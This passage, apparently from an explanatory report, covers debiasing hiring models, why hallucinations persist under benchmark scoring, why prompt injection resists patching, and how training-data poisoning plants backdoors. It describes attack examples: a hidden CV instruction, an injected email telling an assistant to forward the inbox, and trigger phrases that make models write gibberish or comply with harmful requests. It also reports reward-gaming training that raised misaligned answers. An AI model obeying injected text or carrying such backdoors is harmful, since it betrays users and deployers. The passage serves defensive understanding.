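The results below are averages over the four instructions, using the prompts with Meta's description. A plus sign means the model favoured Black or female candidates, and a minus sign means it favoured White or male ones. The test of general ability is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

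| Model | Race gap, before → after (points) | Gender gap, before → after (points) | MMLU score, before → after | Candidates accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 → −0.5 | +0.3 → −0.5 | 75.7% → 75.2% | 80% → 79% |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 → +0.2 | +2.6 → +0.7 | 73.2% → 69.5% | 54% → 67% |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 → +0.5 | +2.0 → +1.1 | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83% → 87% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 → −0.6 | +6.8 → +2.4 | 79.9% → 79.8% | 40% → 33% |

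The repair nearly eliminated the average race gaps on real résumés, even though the directions came from invented scenarios. It also worked with a description of General Motors combined with the demand for top candidates. In the college test, it reduced the gaps even though the directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges, which suggests that the models were inferring race. It slightly overcorrected in Gemma-3 12B, which then favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by about 2 points.

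The averages make the repair look more precise than it was because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one of the four instructions, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points after the repair.

The edit also changed how often the models accepted candidates overall. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. Closing the gap would not by itself raise both rates to 67%, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient, although Karvonen and Marks say that such changes mainly reflect the correction of bias. In Mistral Small 24B, by contrast, the gap closed because the acceptance rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates barely changed.

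An employer would also want to know whether the repaired model chooses the better-qualified candidates. MMLU doesn't measure that, and the experiment had no record of who they were. Debiasing can also affect relevant information, such as a person's profession. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proposes a method for changing gender inside Llama-2-7B, and the method lowered a classifier's accuracy at reading a person's profession from the model by 6.7 points.

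### Does the repair work elsewhere?

Karvonen and Marks applied the repair only to the four open-weight models, because it needs access to a model's internals, which the makers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini don't give customers. The repair also requires someone to name the attribute in advance and supply examples of each group. The experiment covered two races and two genders, and the method of using a midpoint between two groups doesn't automatically extend to a dozen ethnic groups or to age.

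The repair's success with new prompts is encouraging because a related method had failed at this. Nguyen and Tan searched Gemma 2B for 500 directions that together represented race, and replaced each applicant's values along those directions with the average across races. This cut the bias score by 57% in university admissions. The directions they found for admissions also cut the score by 63% in hiring decisions.

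But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of university application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edited model accepted about 4% of applicants, down from 41%. Results were weaker still in Llama 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan conclude that a seemingly trivial change in the prompt may change how a model represents race. Knowing of this result, Karvonen and Marks deliberately took their directions from a different kind of text. Their models were also several times larger, and they edited every layer instead of one. Any of these differences could explain why their method was more robust.

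Later studies give some support to the idea that one repair can reduce bias across several tasks or attributes. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) reduced bias across different prediction tasks by editing activations, but it used a small model that reads tables of data, not a language model. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) used further training instead. After training on examples about gender, Llama-3.1-8B also showed less bias on attributes absent from the training. *DSO* (2025) found that earlier ways of editing activations reduced bias only modestly in language models and harmed performance more than its own method did.

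The problem in *Lipstick on a Pig* persists in larger models. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested a common technique that adds a direction to the activations of Llama-2-7B to switch the gender of the next word. The switch worked 92.6% of the time, but a new classifier could recover the original gender from the edited activations 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit. The paper's new method lowered this to 63.3%, so some of the information remained.

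This technique differs from moving activations to a midpoint, so the figures don't apply directly to the hiring repair. But Karvonen and Marks aimed to stop race and gender from affecting decisions, and they don't claim to have erased either attribute. A model can meet that aim and still contain information about which jobs people associate with women. A new prompt or further training could make that information affect decisions again, so a deployer would have to repeat the paired tests after any such change.

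Debiasing also needs to be tested separately on each type of decision. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for women. Correcting the hiring bias by pushing the model towards men could make the pay gap worse. Moving both groups to a midpoint avoids that mistake, but Karvonen and Marks tested only interview decisions.

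### Repairing text instead of decisions

Researchers have a much harder time finding something definite to equalise in open-ended writing than in a yes-or-no decision. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used steering to make Gemma-3-4B answer prejudiced statements, and examined 47 flawed results by hand. Given "Boys are careless", the model wrote that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility". This treats the genders equally only by extending the insult to everyone. In 25 of the 47 cases, the problem was a conflict between changing the statement and staying faithful to it.

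Instructing a model to avoid bias also does little to reduce it. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), telling a model not to judge people by their physical characteristics lowered the gender bias score of its stories only from 27.3 to 25.2. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) reports that telling models to write unbiased code did not reduce the bias in their programs.

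A company that can't change a model can still use another model to rewrite its output. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tried this on climate change messages that models had written for different audiences, including 660 pairs with one message addressed to men and the other to women. Islam scored each message with an index of assertive, confident and commanding language. A model that had no part in the rewriting then judged how much the two messages in each pair differed in tone.

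Narrowing the gap in the index increased the difference between the messages as scored by the separate model, and scores from a second model of another family showed the same increase. Choosing rewrites by a broader measure of tone, with safeguards to preserve the content, worked better. But even the most effective approach, rewriting both messages, reduced the average difference between messages for men and women by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3.

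## Why can false statements not be corrected one by one?

Marking a language model's statement as false doesn't supply the true one, and the model may replace it with another falsehood, because it can write an unlimited number of sentences. A spam filter, by contrast, has only two possible answers, so ruling out one supplies the other. When the filter blocks a genuine email, the user can mark it as "not spam", and the developer can add it to the training examples with the right label.

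In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These answers are *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements produced by a model. A developer could train the model to reject all three dates, but that would leave 361 other wrong dates for Kalai alone, and hundreds more for every other person whose birthday the model never learned.

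Teaching a model the right answers one at a time can also make it hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others, in which further training on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them.

### Judging a text and writing one

Kalai and colleagues trace many hallucinations to pretraining. *Nature* published a revised version of their work in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their main result links the errors a *base model* (the model after pretraining and before post-training) makes when generating text to the errors it would make when classifying texts as valid or invalid.

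The task uses a collection of plausible texts. Half are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. A classifier has to label each text as valid or as an error. Any base model can do this job, because it gives every text a probability. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the classifier accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

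$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the base model's own output that contains an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of texts the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".
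- $\delta$ measures how poorly *calibrated* the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts the classifier accepts and the share of real text that they make up. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

The factor of 2 comes from the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make. A false text that the classifier accepts makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test collection, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. When the classifier rejects valid texts, a calibrated model must still give the rejected texts as much total probability as they have in real text. Each valid text among them gets at most $1/|E|$, and there are too few of these to account for the total, so most of the probability goes to errors.

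Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of texts about birthdays, and the calibration gap is one percentage point. The question-and-answer version of the inequality has the same form, and here $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The base model must then give wrong answers at least about 18.5% of the time.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real web data contain falsehoods, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. Removing every false document would still leave the errors described by the inequality, because the model doesn't copy them from the training data.

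A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free corpus. Both fit the inequality because they have a large $\delta$, meaning they are bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

### Birthdays that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A base model's hallucination rate on these facts should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. For example, if a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

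Facts that appear once in the corpus help estimate how many facts it is missing, even if the model gets those particular facts right. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, about one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear once, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. It has no basis for preferring the right date to the 364 others. People who write about a birthday usually give a date rather than admit they don't know it, so the model also gives a date, and it is nearly always wrong.

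This rule depends on more assumptions than the main inequality does. It assumes that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's, that each date can be written only one way, and that the questions come up in the same proportions as the facts do in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call a similar assumption in their main result unrealistic, but expect even more errors where it fails. They report that later experiments by other researchers largely support the predicted link between hallucinations, facts that appear only once, and calibration.

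The rule sets a minimum and doesn't account for every hallucination. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training data. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though authors and websites usually mention a publication more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They give a similar explanation for failures at counting letters, since the model processes tokens rather than individual letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

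### Why later training leaves the problem

The inequality places no useful limit on a poorly calibrated model, and developers can deliberately make a model poorly calibrated in post-training. They can reward it for *abstention*, declining to answer because it doesn't know, so that it abstains far more often than people do in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues accept that many forms of post-training reduce hallucinations, but argue that the problem persists because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

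Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Under this marking, a guess with any chance of success is better than an abstention. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, guessing earns

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

points on average, so the model should abstain. For a penalty of $L$ points, guessing pays only if the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% when $L=3$.

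On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that test could score "I don't know" below a helpful answer containing a hallucination.

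To see how this marking affects a simple fix, Kalai and colleagues tested one on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
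| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The repair removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues don't think adding more hallucination tests will help much, because the popular tests would still reward guessing. They propose changing the popular tests into *open-rubric* tests, which include the marking scheme in the question. A question might end with a note that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. Another version might include an instruction to make a best guess because there is no penalty for errors. The tester then varies the penalty and checks whether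 the model abstains more when the penalty is higher.

When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini abstained 1.5% of the time instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. With this statement in the question, a model that usually abstains when unsure therefore no longer scores lower on accuracy than one that guesses.

When the stated penalty for an error was one point, the repair raised the scores of all four models by between 3 and 12 points out of 100. It also raised their scores by 1 or 2 points when errors carried no penalty, but for that case the researchers changed the repair so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This smaller gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining improves accuracy.

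The models still weren't cautious enough when errors carried penalties of 3 or 9 points. Without the repair, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

These experiments show which behaviour a marking scheme favours, but nobody trained a model in them, so they don't show that changing public tests would make developers train more truthful models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. In some work a guess is even welcome. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, gives the example of writing code, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

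### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience is a well-known test that does penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in October 2026 with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, so older results aren't directly comparable. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* guide, the new version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without searching the web or using other tools.

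The results below come from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The setting is the amount of reasoning the tester allows the model.

| Model | Setting | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
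| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 28 October 2026 | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

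Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the other 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The top scorer on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly at its maximum setting. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, a share similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

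Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, Fable scores 67 and Carbon about 53. If it cancels three, they score roughly the same, and if it cancels nine, Carbon scores far higher. This assumes that telling the models the penalty would not change their answers.

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, both at their maximum settings. Gemini 4 Carbon got ten percentage points more of the questions right than Gemini 4 Argon, but its hallucination rate was also higher. At a medium setting, Carbon's hallucination rate was 4%.

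These companies compete on many of the same public tests, so how those tests are scored can't by itself explain why their rates range from 4% to 59%. Developers also decide what to reward in their own training. At least one popular ranking has also started to discourage guessing. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. Under these weights, if a model answers half the questions correctly, a quarter wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, guessing on one more question raises its total only if the guess has more than about a two in three chance of being right.

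AA-Omniscience also shows that a held-out test can still work for factual errors. Across 86 models, net scores on the published and private questions were almost the same, so leaked questions don't seem to have inflated the results. The test estimates how often a model will be wrong on questions of this kind, but it can't identify the false statements the model will make elsewhere.

A hallucination rate means little unless readers know which questions the model was asked and which of them the rate is calculated over. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had corrected its figures to give its best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis' figure of 50% for the same model doesn't contradict either number, because it is calculated only over the questions the model failed to get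 right on a deliberately difficult test.

### Questions about things that don't exist

AA-Omniscience needs a right answer for every question. PhantomBench (Jung and Gonen, June 2026) avoids this by asking about things that don't exist, so any substantive answer is a hallucination. Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones, and kept only those that never appear in the Dolma corpus. A language model then judged whether each answer was an abstention.

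The PhantomBench rate is the share of all questions that the model answered instead of abstaining. Nobody can answer these questions correctly, so there are no correct answers to exclude, and the figures can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience. Among six small open-weight models tested on the full set, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated an invented term as real 6% of the time when asked directly whether it existed, but supplied a meaning 42% of the time when asked what such a term meant. A user who has misread a term is likely to assume it exists and ask what it means.

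Larger models weren't consistently safer. Llama 3.3 70B invented meanings for 51% of the terms, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 26%. Specialist training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about invented medical terms much less often than the general version, but a medical version of Mistral hallucinated about them more often. A legal version also hallucinated more often about invented legal terms.

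Invented names seem to be a reasonable stand-in for obscure real ones. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real concepts, but only at 0.31 with those on common ones. A web search flagged 4.6% of the invented concepts checked as possibly real, but removing them didn't change the findings. Most of the 23 models were small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about those.

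### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala from 2024, covers only calibrated models, so it doesn't show that hallucination is a permanent feature of language models. A developer can train a model to abstain more often than the training text does. The rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon shows that a leading model can usually avoid giving a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. Kalai and colleagues also present hallucination as a result of training goals and marking schemes, not as an unavoidable defect.

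However, abstention can also remove correct answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, checking two answers against each other lowered the models' accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points and took three requests to the model instead of one. Many errors also remained, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. In PhantomBench, the small models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A model can therefore look reliable partly because it abstains on questions it could have answered.

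An abstention may also contain a falsehood. Jung and Gonen reviewed 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented information in 17% of them. When asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B correctly replied that it was not a widely known accident, and then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport that never happened.

Models may be able to abstain more accurately than they do now. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using some questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary information. Before writing its first word, a model scores every possible next token. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that begins an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", from the highest score for any other token. A positive result means the model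 is about to answer.

This measure was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision.

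A small classifier trained on the signals from these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. It doesn't require a correction for each false statement, and it worked on question sets it wasn't trained on. But it can't supply the missing answer, and it needs labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions and, like the activation edits for hiring bias, access to the model's internals.

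### What search can and cannot supply

A model can find a missing fact by searching the web or a company's own documents before it answers, a method called *retrieval*. For example, it can look up a birthday on a public web page instead of having to learn it in pretraining. Someone can also correct or update a document without retraining the model, so facts in a maintained collection can again be corrected more or less one by one. Jung and Gonen noticed that search also often helped commercial chatbots abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because it found no matches. Tests that forbid search, such as AA-Omniscience, may therefore overstate how often a chatbot with search will be wrong.

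Searching adds time and computation to every question. Some organisations can't allow it at all, for instance because a question contains medical records or classified information. Jung and Gonen point out that these are often the settings where mistakes matter most. They also expect search to work less well in languages other than English, where a real concept may have few matches and the model may wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist.

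Even when a model finds a relevant page, the page may be wrong or the model may misreport it. Jung and Gonen consider misreporting a particular risk with terms that were rare in the model's training data. Search also won't help a model count the letters in a word. Some questions have no answer to find, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public. The model must then guess or abstain, and Kalai and colleagues note that a test that scores only accuracy still rewards guessing.

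## Why can security flaws not be patched like software bugs?

A model that searches the web reads pages written by strangers, and those pages can contain instructions. If the model wrongly follows them, this is a security failure called *prompt injection*. Developers fix security flaws in ordinary software by replacing the faulty code. But a model's behaviour comes mainly from billions of parameters adjusted together during training, so there is usually no faulty line to replace.

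### Repairing an ordinary program

Suppose a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens a certain damaged file. An engineer reproduces the bug by opening the file. She traces the crash to its cause, perhaps a line that copies the photo's caption without checking that there is room for it, and adds the missing check. She then opens the file again to confirm that the crash is gone, and runs the program's other tests to confirm that ordinary photos still open.

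*PatchBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can patch security flaws. It uses reproducible past flaws from open-source programs, each with a reference patch that is known to work. An agent's patch has to pass security tests that the agent hasn't seen and ordinary tests of whether the program still does its job. The tasks are hard because the cause is often far from where the program crashes, but there is always some code to find and correct.

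Ordinary patches often fail too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and defending software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker got around the repair, so a patch can stop one attack without removing the underlying weakness. These rounds were part of continuing contests, so the attacker's win rate doesn't measure how often a typical patch fails.

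### Repairing a model

A developer who learns that a chatbot sometimes reveals private data has trouble with every step of this cycle. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced the failure once may not produce it again. Some models also have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger see a model that behaves normally.

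Even a developer who can reproduce the failure can't simply delete the parameters that produce the unwanted answer, because they also help produce acceptable ones. Instead, developers usually train the model further on examples of the attack paired with the right response, but this can backfire. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, in which case training on the collection may teach the model little about other attacks.

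It is also hard to confirm that a model's flaw is gone. An engineer can test a software patch by retrying the damaged file that triggered the bug, but an attacker can reword a prompt in endless ways. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, since slight changes to a picture can make them mislabel it. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), researchers have studied this weakness in image classifiers for over a decade with little progress. Ordinary computing also has some long-lived flaws that nobody can patch, but they are exceptions.

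### Why a database can be protected

Software engineers have solved a problem that looks much like prompt injection, called *SQL injection*. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a library's website asks visitors for an author's name, inserts it into an SQL command and sends the command to its database. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may get the database to carry it out. Attackers have used this method to copy or alter entire databases.

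The remedy is a *parameterised query*. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as data, even if it looks like a command, so the website doesn't have to recognise malicious text.

Prompt injection may not have a similar remedy, although many security specialists assume it does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued against this assumption in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In one of his examples, a recruiter's system tells a model to score each CV against the job requirements, and an applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter regards the request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the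 next token, and nothing in its design separates instructions from data.

Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritise the deployer's instructions, marking outside text as data, or using software to detect suspicious passages. David C accepts that these methods help, but points out that they try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can avoid by rewording. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

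OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

The NCSC's comparison explains why language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, but it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Training might make successful attacks rare. However, a low failure rate is less reassuring for security than for factual errors, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

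### An assistant that cannot send email

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts *confused deputy*, an older term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C advises anyone deploying a language model to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled, and to limit the damage it can do.

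An assistant that summarises a user's email might receive a stranger's message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. If the assistant has permission to send email, it might obey. But if the surrounding software lets it read email and not send it, the assistant can't forward anything, so the programmer doesn't have to predict how the stranger will word the message. The software must also block any other way of sending data out, such as opening web pages.

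Even with this restriction, the stranger can influence the summary. The assistant might leave out an important message or repeat a false claim. But the user can check the summary against the inbox, and a bad summary is usually easier to correct than a leak of private messages.

While a model is processing someone's text, it should have no more privileges than that person, according to a general rule David C repeats from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. The rule limits what the assistant can do for its user, so someone who wants automatic replies would have to accept some risk or approve each reply before it goes out. David C says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

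He also recommends keeping detailed records of what the model reads, writes and tries to do. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, so repeated failed attempts to use a function can reveal the attack early. A deployer can take all these measures without changing the model.

### A few hundred planted documents

Prompt injection affects a model while people are using it, whereas *data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone plants material in the training data to change how the model will behave. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot to plant.

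Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of planted documents mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, which would make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

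The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team tested the backdoor by measuring the perplexity of the models' output. A rise of 50 indicates noticeably garbled writing, and the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200.

The 250 planted documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training set. People can check a filtered corpus only by reading samples, and a sample is very unlikely to contain anything so rare. If the documents in that training set averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be 260 million of them, and about one in a million would be planted. A team that read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a planted one. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 3.1 million, which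 would take one person nearly 18 years of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute.

The readers would also have to recognise a planted document. Gibberish is easy to spot, but other planted text might look ordinary. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bouaziz and others in which a model learned a secret response that never appeared in its training data, so a filter searching for that response would have found nothing.

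Testing the finished model may not reveal a backdoor either. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that included planted examples to make it comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of planted examples again largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed. A held-out test set is a poor defence because it contains the trigger only if the tester already knows it.

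These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a commercial chatbot. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the backdoors had simple effects, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. More complicated behaviour might need more planted text. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training, and describes earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Further clean training may remove some backdoors, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether it has worked.

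### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clean data can also help create a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that planted examples with little effect on their own can produce one when a developer mixes them with clean examples of the same kind.

The researchers' main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. It built on an earlier finding that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The researchers told the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered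 in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the researchers trained a copy on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps, it still never answered in German. Even 20 times as many planted lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the planted data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to credit the task. The clean data has the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model. If $n_p$ is the number of planted examples and $n_c$ the number of closely matching clean ones, the share of the trait that appears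 when someone mentions the name is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + n_c}}.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 planted examples with no clean data, and about 76% with 100,000 clean examples. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation.

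The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on examples of an assistant gaming the rules used to score its work, each with an instruction asking for this behaviour. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When these examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate stayed close to its original level under an ordinary instruction, so a routine safety test could have missed the change.

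When developers buy or collect data in batches, testing a model trained on one batch alone can't show that the batch is safe, because the danger depends on the rest of the data, which may change later. But clean data doesn't always strengthen poison. Unrelated clean data removed the German effect, and earlier studies found that clean data could weaken poison or make little difference. The language experiments covered only further training of two small models, so it's unknown whether the same happens in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of each batch, such as distinctive templates, before mixing the batches, but they haven't tested this defence.

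### Proofs about ordinary code

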